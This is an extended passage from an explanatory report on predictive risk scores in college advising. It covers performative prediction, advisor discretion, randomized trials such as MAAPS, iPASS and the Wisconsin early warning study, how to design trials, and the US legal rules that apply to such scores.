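Researchers in machine learning call this performative prediction, meaning prediction that influences the outcome it is trying to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to economists who worried that publishing a forecast would change the economy. They write the outcome y as a function of the prediction ŷ:

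y = R(ŷ)

A prediction is stable if it comes true once people have acted on it, so that ŷ = R(ŷ). In the changed-majors case, R(ŷ) = 0.40 + 0.375 × ŷ, and the only stable prediction is 0.64. In the tutoring case, no prediction is stable because the outcome drops from 40 to 30 percent at the threshold, so a prediction of 30 percent leads to an outcome of 40 percent, and a prediction of 40 percent leads to an outcome of 30 percent.

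Economists proved in the 1950s that a stable prediction always exists if R has no jumps. Perdomo and co-authors, who founded the field in 2020, proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if people respond weakly enough to the predictions and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In the changed-majors case, each retraining leaves the prediction 0.375 times as far from 64 percent as before, so the gap shrinks from 24 points to 9 and then to about 3.

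A stable model may still be bad. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a college collects at such a point will not contradict the model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that analysts can always find predictions that influence outcomes and remain calibrated, but that such predictions are not always desirable.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also point out that a model can become more accurate either by learning existing patterns better or by pushing people toward outcomes that are easier to predict, which they call steering. If an advising office moved every flagged student out of a major, its predictions of failure in that major would be perfect. If a model's accuracy improves after a college starts showing its flags to advisors, the college should check which of the two has happened.

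### What advisors know that the model doesn't

Advisors can break these cycles if they notice things that the records leave out. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman and colleagues looked for evidence of this in five Georgia State advisors' logs from a trial that raised graduation rates, and in 1,888 comments the advisors wrote about their 5,269 meetings.

For the test, the researchers paired students who had nearly identical records and were enrolled in the same semester. For one kind of advice, such as making a degree plan, they randomly swapped the two students' entries in about half the pairs. They then measured how closely the advice matched the students' results, and repeated this many times. If advisors had based their advice only on the record, the real data would look much like the swapped versions. If the real advice matched the results better than almost all the swapped versions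 did, it reflected something missing from the record or affected the results itself.

The researchers tested whether each of 20 kinds of advice was linked to better or worse results, since good advice to a struggling student can go along with poor grades. They found links for five. Students who made a degree plan were more likely to have a term GPA of at least 3.5, and students who received a recommended schedule were more likely to enroll the next term. Correcting a schedule, warning about progress toward a degree and telling a student to make an appointment were each linked to lower grades. Advice in the first year had no detectable link to results after four years.

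The estimate that two of three interventions may have drawn on outside knowledge is the combined share of these five kinds, which made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions. It is probably too high for two reasons. It counts every intervention of a kind that passed the test, including routine ones. The record in the test also consisted mainly of what the university knew when students enrolled, such as high school grades and test scores, while models like Navigate's also use college grades and credits. An advisor who reacted to a bad fall semester would therefore seem to have information that the algorithm lacked.

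Schechtman and colleagues also prove that no analysis of such records alone can establish expertise. By their definition, an expert choice helps the student, rests on information the algorithm lacks, and works because of that information. Suppose 100 students have identical records. Advisors make degree plans with 50 of them, and 40 of those pass, compared with 25 of the other 50. The data would be the same whether the advisors found the students whom a plan would help or made plans that did nothing with the best-organized students, 40 of whom would have passed anyway.

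The comments help decide between such explanations. One advisor arranged classes close together for a student whose health made walking difficult. Another, talking to a pre-nursing student who was struggling with math, wrote, "Without being discouraging, I explained the GPA requirements." These comments suggest that warnings accompany low grades because advisors give them to students in trouble. Other comments weaken the case because they show that some students had asked for the advice themselves, and a student who asks about next term's schedule probably already plans to return.

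The researchers had no access to the risk scores from the trial, so they could not tell when advisors followed or overruled a flag. A college that wants to know can ask advisors to record, after each meeting, whether they agreed with the flag.

### Telling students they are at risk

The Georgia State trial can't show how students react to the label either, because advisors could see each student's predicted support level in Navigate but students could not. Outside the trial, advisors decide whether to show it. Robinson saw his yellow mark and told Barshay and Aslanian, "It doesn't really scare me," adding that it reminded him to keep up with his work. His advisor, Joshua Reaves, usually doesn't show a warning at first. He asks questions until the student starts talking.

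Iris Palmer of New America fears the opposite reaction, in which students who learn of a flag become discouraged and the prediction comes true. Schechtman and colleagues add that the stigma of a flag may be worse where Black students are a small minority than at Georgia State, where they are the largest group. Robinson's calm response doesn't resolve either concern. He was one B student who liked the alternative his advisor suggested, and a student told to give up engineering might feel differently.

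Student reporters at Georgia State found in a 2019 poll that many students did not know the university predicted their risk of dropping out. The flag affects these students only through how their advisors treat them, and an advisor who expects a student to fail may give less ambitious advice without mentioning risk.

A college can safely test the wording of its messages. It could send half of 2,000 flagged students a plain invitation to meet and the other half one that mentions a specific concern, such as a low chemistry grade. If about 30 percent normally reply, the difference in reply rates will have a margin of error of four percentage points. The college should also compare how many students in each half are still enrolled a year later, because a worrying message may bring in more students now and drive some of them away later.

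### Training and trust

Advisors need to know how much weight to give a flag, but often nobody has told them. At the universities The Markup examined, faculty and advisors with access to the scores had rarely, if ever, learned how the software calculated the scores or how to interpret them. Palmer told The Markup that the tools could be valuable if schools trained their staff and the software clearly explained each score.

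The most useful fact for an advisor is probably how often flags are wrong at her own college. If almost half of flagged students would return without help, as in the earlier hypothetical class of 1,000, she has good reason to begin with questions, as Reaves does.

Advisors also need a way to dispute flags. The University of Montana's *Student Support Predictive Model and Success Markers* links to a form on which they can report a support level that doesn't seem right, and the university planned to use the reports to make adjustments. A university can also use such reports to check advisors' judgment. Suppose advisors dispute 80 flags and 60 of those students return, while only half of the other flagged students do. The advisors have probably noticed something the model missed, unless they gave those students more help than the others.

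Advisors may lack the time, as well as the training, to question a flag, especially if they have too many students. *The Priority?* (Flaherty, 2026) reported that, in a November 2026 survey of student success leaders, many institutions were struggling to collect and use student data and to find the money and staff to try new approaches.

### Chatbots and the scores

Many of the leaders in Flaherty's survey see promise in AI. If a college gave a chatbot access to risk scores, the chatbot could send a student messages influenced by her score without an advisor deciding whether to use the score.

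Eastern Washington University's chatbot, Swoop, texts students every week about their studies, money, health and engagement, and their answers feed into the university's early alerts alongside Navigate360. *EWU Case Study*, published by the chatbot's vendor, EdSights, describes this system and also advertises automatic "persistence insights" about individual students. A student who tells Swoop that she is short of money may prompt an alert to staff. That could get her a grant, but she should know before she answers that people will see what she writes.

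Schechtman and colleagues doubt that language models can replace advisors, because the models often handle rare cases poorly and students may need a relationship with someone before they discuss sensitive problems. They suggest using the models to train new advisors or do routine paperwork.

A college can check whether its chatbot uses risk scores by creating two test accounts that differ only in their score and sending the same questions from both. Language models vary their wording between answers, so the college should repeat each question many times and look for consistent differences, especially in what the chatbot says about changing majors.

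## Measuring whether flagged students do better

A rise in the graduation rate after a college buys the software is weak evidence that flags help students, because the college is usually changing other things too. Colleges often judge the flags this way anyway.

### Before and after

The 23-point rise in Georgia State's graduation rate is counted from 2003, and since then the university has tripled its number of advisors as well as signing a contract with EAB in 2011. Graduation rates also respond slowly. The six-year rate for 2014 covers students who entered in 2008 and had already spent three years at the university when it signed the contract. The university's small grants to students with unpaid bills may have helped too. Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (2023) describes an evaluation that concluded the grants shortened students' time to a degree. Nobody can divide the 23 points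 among these changes, because the same students experienced all of them.

Smaller rises in return rates at other colleges may be due to chance. If every freshman has an 80 percent chance of returning, the return rates of two classes of 1,000 can still differ by 3 points. If a college buys software after an unusually bad year, its return rate will probably recover whether or not the software works.

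A comparison with similar colleges is more informative. If a college's rate rises from 48 to 54 percent while the rate at similar colleges without the software rises from 50 to 54, the college can credit the software with at most 2 points of its gain. Those 2 points also include the effect of anything else the college did that the others did not.

### Course Signals

Purdue University's Course Signals showed students a red, yellow or green light for each course. Its predictions used demographic data, activity on the course website and earlier academic records, according to *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024). Purdue reported that students who had taken two or more courses with the software were more likely to stay at the university than students who had taken none.

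In 2013 Mike Caulfield, an educational technologist, pointed out that the causation could run the other way. Students who stay longer take more courses, so they are more likely to take one that uses the software. Alfred Essa, an analytics researcher, then simulated students on whom the software had no effect and got a similar pattern.

A hypothetical class of 1,000 freshmen shows how this happens. Each term, a coin toss decides whether a student takes a course that uses the software, which has no effect. After the fall term 200 students leave, and another 80 leave after the spring.

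| Courses taken with the software | Students | Returned for a second year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 180 (60%) |
| One | 500 | 360 (72%) |
| Two | 200 | 180 (90%) |

Students who left after the fall could not have taken two such courses, so the last row includes only students who stayed past the term with the most departures. The college can avoid this error by grouping students by the courses they took in the fall. Of the 500 students who had the software that term, 72 percent returned, the same share as among the other 500.

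Colleges can make the same mistake with advising records. Students who have met an advisor three times have stayed enrolled long enough to have three meetings, so comparing them with students who never met an advisor will make advising look effective even if it does nothing.

### The MAAPS trial

Random assignment solves these problems because chance alone decides which students get the extra help. The largest trial of advising with predictive alerts in American universities is Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS). Georgia State led it with a grant from the US Department of Education, and Ithaka S+R, a nonprofit research group, independently evaluated it.

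In the summer of 2016, 11 large public universities identified about 20,000 new students who had low incomes or whose parents had not finished college. Ithaka S+R randomly chose 10,946 of them and split them into two groups. It later removed 457 who turned out not to qualify or had never enrolled at the university that identified them. Another 452 opted out or died, which left 10,037 for the analysis.

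One group of students kept their university's usual advising. The other also got a dedicated advisor, who typically had no more than 150 students, helped them plan their degrees, and contacted them when an alert showed they were off track. Ten universities ended the extra advising after three years, while Georgia State continued it.

Six years after the students started, Ithaka S+R counted how many had graduated and how many had persisted, meaning they had either graduated or were still enrolled at least half time. It included students who had moved to another college, so the 590 who graduated elsewhere were not counted as dropouts.

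| | Usual advising | Extra advising |
|---|---|---|
| **All 11 universities** | | |
| Graduated | 70% | 70% |
| Graduated or still enrolled | 77% | 76% |
| **Georgia State** | | |
| Graduated | 61% | 68% |
| Graduated, Black students | 55% | 70% |
| Graduated, other students | 68% | 69% |
| **UC Riverside** | | |
| Graduated | 78% | 77% |
| Graduated or still enrolled | 85% | 80% |

On average, the extra advising had no detectable effect on either outcome. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that paid for the later follow-up, judged the study to be well conducted.

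These figures include everyone the universities offered an advisor, even students who never met one. That is the right measure for a college deciding whether to pay for a program, but it understates the effect on students who used it. At four of the universities, between a third and a half of the advising group had not met their new advisor in person by the end of the second year. If half the students took part and their graduation rate rose by 3 points, the whole group's rate would rise by 1.5 points.

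### How small an effect the trial could detect

Whether a trial can detect an effect depends on how much two groups would differ by chance. If a share p of students graduate, and the groups have n₁ and n₂ students, the margin of error of the difference is:

1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

For the whole trial, with p at 0.70 and groups of 5,092 and 4,945 students, the margin is about 1.8 percentage points. At Georgia State, with groups of 476 and 488, it is about 6 points. A difference smaller than the margin would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

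A true effect equal to the margin of error has only a 50% chance of being statistically significant. For an 80% chance, the effect would have to be about 2.5 points across all 11 universities, or between 8 and 9 points at a single university. The overall result therefore rules out a large average gain. Nine of the universities found no significant effect, but their individual tests would have missed a 4-point gain most of the time.

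Buyers should compare these limits with the gains vendors use in their sales calculations. EAB's example of a $1.1 million return assumes the college keeps one more student in every hundred. A trial would need about 33,000 students in each group, more than six times as many as MAAPS had, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 1-point rise in a graduation rate of 70 percent. A gain of that size might still pay for the software, but a single college could not confirm it from its own results.

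### Explaining Georgia State

Georgia State's 7-point gain amounts to about 34 additional graduates among the 488 students offered the advising. If the advising had no effect, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur at a single university 1.8 percent of the time. But the trial had 11 universities, and the probability that at least one would show such a gap is 1 − 0.982¹¹, or about 18 percent.

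Ithaka S+R also used a looser standard than most researchers, calling a result significant if chance would produce it less than 10 percent of the time. It made 22 comparisons, two outcomes at each of 11 universities, so chance alone would produce about two significant results. It found two, Georgia State's graduation gain and UC Riverside's drop in persistence. The Riverside result compares 38 students still enrolled in the usual-advising group with 20 in the other group, and Ithaka S+R could not explain it.

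The estimated effects on graduation at the other nine universities ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 2. The 11 estimates vary about as much as chance alone would produce if the advising had the same effect everywhere.

Georgia State's result may also have causes other than chance. The university had invented the program, so an observer would have picked it in advance as the most likely to succeed. It was also one of two universities where the new advisor was the student's only advisor. Elsewhere, many students preferred the departmental advisor they already had, and some of those advisors questioned why the new ones were there. The other university that used a single advisor lost staff and was slow to get an alert system working. Ithaka S+R also credits Georgia State with better alerts and support services, though Georgia State's advisors did not contact students more often than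 advisors elsewhere.

The longer advising may also have helped, but Ithaka S+R reports its length inconsistently. It says Georgia State provided the advising through the sixth year, 2021–22, but also that the program ended there in spring 2020. If the earlier date is right, the students got four years of extra advising, only one more than students elsewhere.

The gain for Black students calls for even more caution. Ithaka S+R began analyzing Black students separately partway through the trial, at the request of the universities' alliance, which was planning a program for them. Ithaka S+R suggests that Black students benefited because they got more help, but the difference in help seems too small to explain a gain of 15 points for them and 1 point for other students. Black students received an average of 47 interventions over four years, and other students received 42. Black students also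 had more room to improve, since only 55 percent graduated with the usual advising.

A 15-point gain for Black students is also hard to reconcile with the published figures for a broader group of minority students. Georgia State had 562 students from underrepresented racial and ethnic minorities in the trial, and their graduation rate rose by only 6 points. If the 418 Black students among them gained 15 points, the other 144 must have done about 20 points worse with the extra advising. There is no obvious reason why advising would hurt those students. Random variation in small groups is a better explanation, and it may have inflated the Black students' gain as well.

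Georgia State's advising probably helped, but by less than 7 points. With this many students in the trial, a true gain of 3 points could reach statistical significance only if the measured gain were roughly double that by chance. Another university with a similar advising system would have to repeat the trial to settle the question.

The trial also provides evidence on whether predictive tools push Black students out of science, as some fear. In spring 2020, 16 percent of Black students in Georgia State's part of the trial were majoring in science, technology, engineering or math, the same share as among the other students. That is reassuring, but a better test would compare Black students who got the extra advising with Black students who did not.

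### The iPASS trial

In 2013, the Gates Foundation began funding Integrated Planning and Advising for Student Success (iPASS), which paid for degree-planning tools, early alerts and predictive analytics at 45 colleges. Three of them later took part in a randomized trial with 8,011 students: California State University, Fresno; the University of North Carolina at Charlotte; and Montgomery County Community College in Pennsylvania. *Using Technology to Redesign College Advising and Student Support* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

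All the students already had the standard version of iPASS. For two semesters, half or slightly fewer got more messages and alerts and, in many cases, a compulsory advising meeting. The researchers followed all the students for four semesters.

| | Fresno | Montgomery | Charlotte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the trial | 1,219 | 2,989 | 3,803 |
| Enrolled in fourth semester, enhanced advising | 83% | 29% | 78% |
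| Enrolled in fourth semester, standard advising | 80% | 30% | 78% |
| Credits earned, enhanced advising | 43.8 | 12.5 | 46.3 |
| Credits earned, standard advising | 42.9 | 13.4 | 46.2 |

Fresno's small gains are well within the range of chance. At Montgomery, the students with enhanced advising did slightly worse. They earned 0.8 fewer credits, and 39.6 percent were enrolled in the third semester, compared with 43.5 percent of the others. Miller and colleagues blame the college's practice of blocking students from registering until they had seen an advisor. Some of its seven-week courses started mid-semester, and a student who tried to add one could miss the deadline before getting the block lifted.

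The program may have failed because it changed so little. Students with enhanced advising averaged between zero and two more advisor meetings than the others. Miller and colleagues contrast this with a program at the City University of New York that nearly doubled graduation rates. Students in that program had an average of 38 advisor meetings in their first year, about 32 more than students outside it.

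Many advisors also didn't believe the risk scores. Montgomery used a Civitas Learning model to find students for the trial. Some of the students it picked had high GPAs, were close to graduating or already had degrees, according to *Studying Enhancements to Colleges’ iPASS Practices*, an interim report from MDRC, which ran the trial with Columbia University's Community College Research Center. Advisors discovered this when these students came to their compulsory meetings, annoyed that they couldn't register.

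Those scores may have been accurate. The model predicted whether a student would enroll again the next semester, and a student who is about to graduate usually won't. The problem would then be the target, which counts finishing a degree as leaving. A college can avoid this by not scoring students who are due to graduate, or by counting graduation as a success.

At Charlotte, the university wanted to select students with a GPA above 2.0 but less than a 70 percent predicted chance of graduating. An error in the predictive system gave many students incorrect scores, and the first group the university selected had an average GPA of about 3.05. Some of these students were never at risk, so extra advising could not have helped them much. This makes the trial a weaker test of advising for students who need it.

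Advisors at both colleges stopped relying on the scores and used grades and what students told them instead. They got somewhat more out of alerts from instructors than out of the scores. *Lessons Learned From Advising Redesigns at Three Colleges* (Kalamkarian, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2020) found these alerts useful to a degree but hard to collect. The alerts sometimes gave no reason for the concern, and students who received unexplained alerts told researchers they found them confusing or discouraging.

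Many advisors also deliberately avoided treating students in the two groups differently, out of a sense of fairness, and used the new interview questions with both. The What Works Clearinghouse, the Education Department's review service, gave the study its highest rating in *Using Technology to Redesign College Advising and Student Support* (2021). That rating reflects the random assignment and the small number of students lost from the data, but it does not guarantee that the two groups got noticeably different advising.

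### Testing the label in Wisconsin

Both trials tested a package of extra staff time, meetings, messages and alerts. A study of Wisconsin's public schools comes closer to testing the flag itself. The state ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues. The system used more than 40 facts about each middle school student to estimate their chance of graduating from high school on time, and labeled them low, moderate or high risk.

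*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used the thresholds between these labels as a natural experiment, much as the University of Washington researchers used scholarship cut-offs. Students scoring just under about 75.5 percent got the "high" label, and those just over it got "moderate".

The researchers had scores and outcomes for about 215,000 eighth-graders, but only 1,888 were close enough to that threshold to use. The "high" label appeared to raise a student's chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. Moving from "low" to "moderate" appeared to add 2.2 points, but that estimate was also inconclusive.

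An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a school near the bottom third of Wisconsin's graduation rates and one well above average. It would also be surprising, because the state did not tell schools how to act on the scores. Liu, Raji and colleagues note that the state also kept no systematic record of the help students got, so nobody can tell whether schools that used the label well got better results than schools that ignored it.

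The study also gives some evidence on whether the label harms students. Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee student, told The Markup that with such labels "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them." The interval makes a drop of more than 2 points unlikely for students near the threshold. It can't show how the label affected students with much lower scores, or how it made any of the students feel.

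Wisconsin's predictions were reasonably accurate, with a c-statistic of 0.80. About 97 percent of students labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with about 70 percent of those labeled high risk. But Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have done as much good by directing help to schools and districts instead of individuals. Five schools produced 10 percent of the state's dropouts, and within a school, students' test scores and other individual characteristics were only weakly related to whether they graduated. The researchers assume that help works equally well for every student who isn't already very likely to graduate, and they caution against applying their argument to places less like Wisconsin. The closest equivalent for a single university is helping whole courses.

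Perdomo and colleagues also summarize two randomized trials of early warning systems in schools. In one, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states adopted a system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly less common in those schools than in the others, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial was long enough to show an effect on graduation.

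### A trial of the score itself

A university can't learn from any of these studies whether its advisors do better with risk scores than without them. At Georgia State, even the students who received usual advising benefited from data and early outreach. The other group differed mainly in having advisors with more time, so the 7-point gain can't be credited to the software.

Plak and colleagues (2022) tested a risk score more directly than MAAPS or iPASS did. In their randomized experiment at a large Dutch university, student counselors received risk information about individual first-year students. Counseling with this information did not reduce first-year dropout or increase the credits students earned, though the result may not hold at universities with different counseling.

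An American university with an advising platform could run a similar trial cheaply. It would calculate scores for all students as usual but show advisors the scores for only a random half. The other half would keep the same advisors, who would still see these students' grades and credits. Their screens should read "score not available" for these students, because an advisor could take a blank space to mean that a student is safe.

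At the end of the year, the university would take all students who scored below the threshold and compare the return rate of the half whose flags it had hidden with that of the other half. If 2,000 students score below the threshold and about 60 percent normally return, the difference in return rates would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Combining three years of students would reduce that to about 2.5 points.

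The result could still be misleading if the flags only move help from one student to another. Suppose 2,000 students are flagged, advisors can see the flags for 1,000 of them, and the advisors have time for 1,000 calls, each of which raises a student's chance of returning by 10 percentage points. Without flags, they would call 500 students in each half, and 100 more students would return. With flags, they call 800 students in the visible half and 200 in the hidden half, so 80 more students return in the visible half and 20 more in the hidden half. The visible half's return rate is 6 percentage points higher, but the total gain is still 100 students.

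To detect this, the university can hide all the flags from a random group of advisors and compare their students with everyone else's. This also keeps advisors from carrying over what they learn from one group to the other, as advisors did with the interview questions in the iPASS trial. But it takes more students than randomizing them individually, because students who share an advisor tend to have similar outcomes. If each advisor has m students in the comparison, and a share r of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between advisors, the university needs 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many students. With 50 students per advisor and r at 2 percent, it needs about twice as many.

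The trial should also compare the score with a simpler rule, such as a GPA cut-off. Suppose each method flags 500 students and 350 are on both lists. The choice of method then affects only the other 150 students on each list. The university can randomly decide, for each of these 300, whether advisors see a flag. If a flag and the call that follows help the students picked only by the score more than those picked only by the GPA rule, the score is better at finding students who benefit. With so few students in each group, the university would have to repeat the test for several years.

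Whatever the design, the university should record what advisors did for each student, which Wisconsin did not do. It should also track students who transfer, as MAAPS did. Before it sees any results, it should write down its main outcome and the groups it will analyze separately. The MAAPS researchers registered their plan only after posting two years of results, according to Arnold Ventures.

A college that has already shown flags to everyone can use Wisconsin's method on its old records by comparing students just above and just below its threshold. Even with 1,888 students near the threshold, Wisconsin's estimate had a margin of error of almost 7 points, and most universities would have to combine many years of records to get that many students.

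## What the law requires

Federal law limits who may see people's records and how American universities may treat people based on race or disability, but no federal law requires a university to test a risk score before acting on it. Colorado and California have adopted rules on automated decisions that apply from January 1, 2027, and the European Union has agreed to delay its strictest requirements. Some of these laws cover only certain kinds of colleges.

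| | Public university | Private nonprofit | For-profit college | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution | Yes | No | No | In force |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force against intentional discrimination |
| FERPA, the student records law | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Probably | Yes | Yes | Starts January 1, 2027 |
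| California's rules on automated decisions | No | No | If large enough | Start January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delay agreed in May 2026 |

Title VI and FERPA apply to colleges that take federal money, as nearly all do. The EU AI Act applies to an American university only if it uses a system, or the system's results, in the EU.

### Unequal effects under federal law

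Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in any program that receives federal money. From the 1970s the Education Department's regulations also covered disparate impact. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody's guide for colleges, *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), if the department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) found that a neutral policy fell more heavily on one race, the college had to show that the policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative existed. A racial gap in risk-score flags could therefore be enough to start an investigation.

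In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private parties cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to the government. The government has now stopped enforcing that standard. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) did the same for colleges, effective July 24, 2026. The Department of Education argues that the old provisions let demographic data alone prove a violation and so pushed schools into racial balancing.

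Students can still complain to OCR or sue over intentional discrimination. A racial gap remains one piece of evidence in such a case. In *Village of Arlington Heights* (1977), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh a policy's effect together with its history and any departures from normal procedure. But under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), intent means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A college that checks its flags, finds a gap and keeps the model has not intentionally discriminated by that alone, so fear of finding a gap is a weak reason not to check.

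The administration regards comparing outcomes by race as itself a form of discrimination, according to Ma (2026), in *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools*. But the July rule left in place the duty to keep compliance data and hand it over on request. Nixon Peabody says a college's best defense against a claim of intentional discrimination may be records showing that it applied neutral criteria consistently.

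The rule may not last. The department issued it without asking for public comment, relying on an exemption for rules about grants, loans and contracts, and opponents will probably challenge that choice in court. A college that deletes its data on flags by race now could need the data later if a court strikes down the rule.

The July rule changed only the Title VI regulations, and two other sources of law still cover unintended discriminatory effects. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a private college may not use eligibility criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are necessary, and public universities face a similar rule. If a student takes three courses a term because of a disability, and a nursing program rejects the student for the resulting low score, the student could bring a claim under the Act.

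Colleges also have continuing obligations under state law, and Nixon Peabody names California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island among the states that impose them. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 restored at state level much of the protection lost in *Sandoval*. It bars state and local government, including public universities, from using criteria that have the effect of discriminating by race, and people harmed by such criteria can sue within two years.

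### Race as an input and race as a correction

In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had broken the law by giving weight to applicants' race. The majority found the universities' goals too vague to measure and their racial categories too crude. It also reasoned that "college admissions are zero-sum", so favoring some applicants disadvantages others. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, and a college may credit the courage or determination that an essay shows.

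A college may not use race as an input to an admissions model, add points by race, or set a separate threshold for one race. The training data are a less obvious problem. A model that imitates a committee's past decisions, as GRADE did, may have learned from years when the committee was allowed to consider race, and it can partly reproduce any racial preference in those decisions through zip codes and high schools. An admissions office buying such a model should ask which years' decisions it was trained on.

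The Court did not decide whether its reasoning covers advising. In February 2025 the Education Department claimed in a letter that the ruling covers advising, financial aid and administrative support. A federal judge in Maryland struck the letter down that August, and the department later dropped its appeal. In November 2026 the Justice and Education Departments withdrew seven older guidance documents, including advice to colleges on race-conscious admissions, according to The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026). Guidance never bound colleges as a statute does, but a college can no longer cite those documents to show that it followed the government's advice.

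The zero-sum argument applies to advising whenever places are scarce. In the Virginia course model, adding race lowered a Black student's score from 50 to about 43. If the college calls everyone below 45, she gets a call and a White student with the same record does not. He is treated differently because of race, and a good purpose is not enough to make that lawful. In 2023 the Court accepted very few justifications for treating people differently by race, chiefly remedying specific, illegal past discrimination. A college would struggle to show that correcting a calibration problem is such a remedy.

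The techniques that Gándara and colleagues tested carry different legal risks depending on when they use race. The disparate impact remover needs each current student's race to adjust that student's inputs, so it is open to the same objection as a separate threshold. Reweighting and exponentiated gradient reduction can use race only during training, so the finished formula gives two students with identical records the same score, whatever their race.

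Whether race-aware training is lawful remains unsettled, but two cases that did not involve predictive models suggest where the limits lie. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court sided with firefighters, most of them White, after New Haven threw out promotion exam results because of their racial pattern. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's race-blind admission rules, although the school board had wanted a more diverse student body. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision. A college is therefore on firmer ground if it compares several race-blind models before scoring anyone, and picks one partly because its errors are more even across racial groups, than if it discards this year's flags after seeing who got them.

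### Student records and vendors

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) generally requires a student's consent before a college discloses her records. But the regulations let colleges treat a contractor as a "school official", so they can send vendors years of records without that consent. The contractor must do work the college would otherwise give its own employees, and the college must directly control how the contractor uses and maintains the records. The contractor may use the records only for the purpose for which it received them. The college must also describe in its yearly notice to students whom it counts as a school official.

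This makes the contract important. The exception is hard to apply to a vendor that uses one college's identifiable records to build a product for another, although a college may release records once it has properly removed all identifying details. If a vendor passes records on improperly, the Education Department can require the college to deny the vendor access to its records for at least five years. But the college's control extends only to records. FERPA gives it no right to see the vendor's formula, and UMass Amherst could comply with the law without having a description of its own model.

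A risk score stored under a student's name is very probably part of her education record under FERPA, so she can ask to see it, and the college must show her within 45 days. She can also ask the college to correct inaccurate information, such as a wrongly entered grade used to calculate the score. She can't use this process to contest the prediction itself, because it covers errors in the record and not judgments. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students cannot sue under FERPA, so she can only complain to the Education Department.

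People who never enroll have none of these rights, because FERPA defines a student as someone who is or has been in attendance. A rejected applicant cannot use FERPA to find out how GRADE or a yield model scored her.

In May 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported on scores that rank people by their predicted behavior, including scores for students. The report, *Consumer Protection*, found that federal laws covered such scores only in limited circumstances. It asked Congress to consider more protection, such as a right to see and correct the data behind a score and to learn how others use it. Two broad privacy bills came closest to providing these rights. A House committee approved one in July 2022 by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. The other stalled in committee in 2024.

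### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required users of AI systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. A federal court blocked it in April 2026, two months before it was due to start (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14, the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. It focuses on notice, explanation and human review, and applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

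The act covers software whose output materially influences a "consequential decision", which includes decisions about education enrollment and opportunity. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result, which it can do by ranking or scoring people. A score like GRADE's, which determined how closely staff read each file, would very likely qualify.

The act exempts advertising and marketing, so a college can still rank prospects to decide who gets a brochure. It also exempts routine student support that doesn't materially influence a consequential decision, which should include a flag that leads only to a phone call. But the act applies if a nursing program uses the same flag to turn students away.

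It is harder to tell whether the act covers financial aid. A price less favorable than the terms for people in a similar position counts only if it is likely to limit or effectively deny someone's access. Suppose two applicants have the same grades and the same need, and a yield model leads the college to offer one of them $8,000 less because she seems eager to enroll. She has a good argument that the act applies if she can't enroll without the money, but a weaker one if she borrows more and enrolls anyway.

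A college covered by the act must tell people beforehand that it uses such software, and a prominent public notice is enough. After an adverse outcome, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can then ask the college to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence, must not default to the software's output, and must have the authority to change the decision. Neither the act nor FERPA lets anyone demand that a score be corrected.

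Vendors must describe to colleges their products' intended uses, training data and known limitations. They don't have to measure errors by race, so a vendor that has never done so may have little to disclose. A contract clause is void if it makes one party pay for the other's unlawful discrimination.

The act applies to nonprofits, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a comparison of the two states' rules. The act binds any "person doing business in Colorado", which leaves unclear whether it covers public universities. But it has special provisions for institutions subject to FERPA, most of which are public schools and colleges, and it refers to school districts' complaint procedures. Those provisions would make little sense if the legislature had meant to exclude public institutions, so a public university should assume that the act applies to it.

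The act's FERPA provisions let a college use its existing records procedures instead of building new ones, but only if it offers a reasonable way to request correction and reconsideration. This works for enrolled students, but rejected applicants have no FERPA rights, so a college that relies on those procedures alone may leave them with no way to ask for review. An admissions office would be wise to let applicants request correction and reconsideration too.

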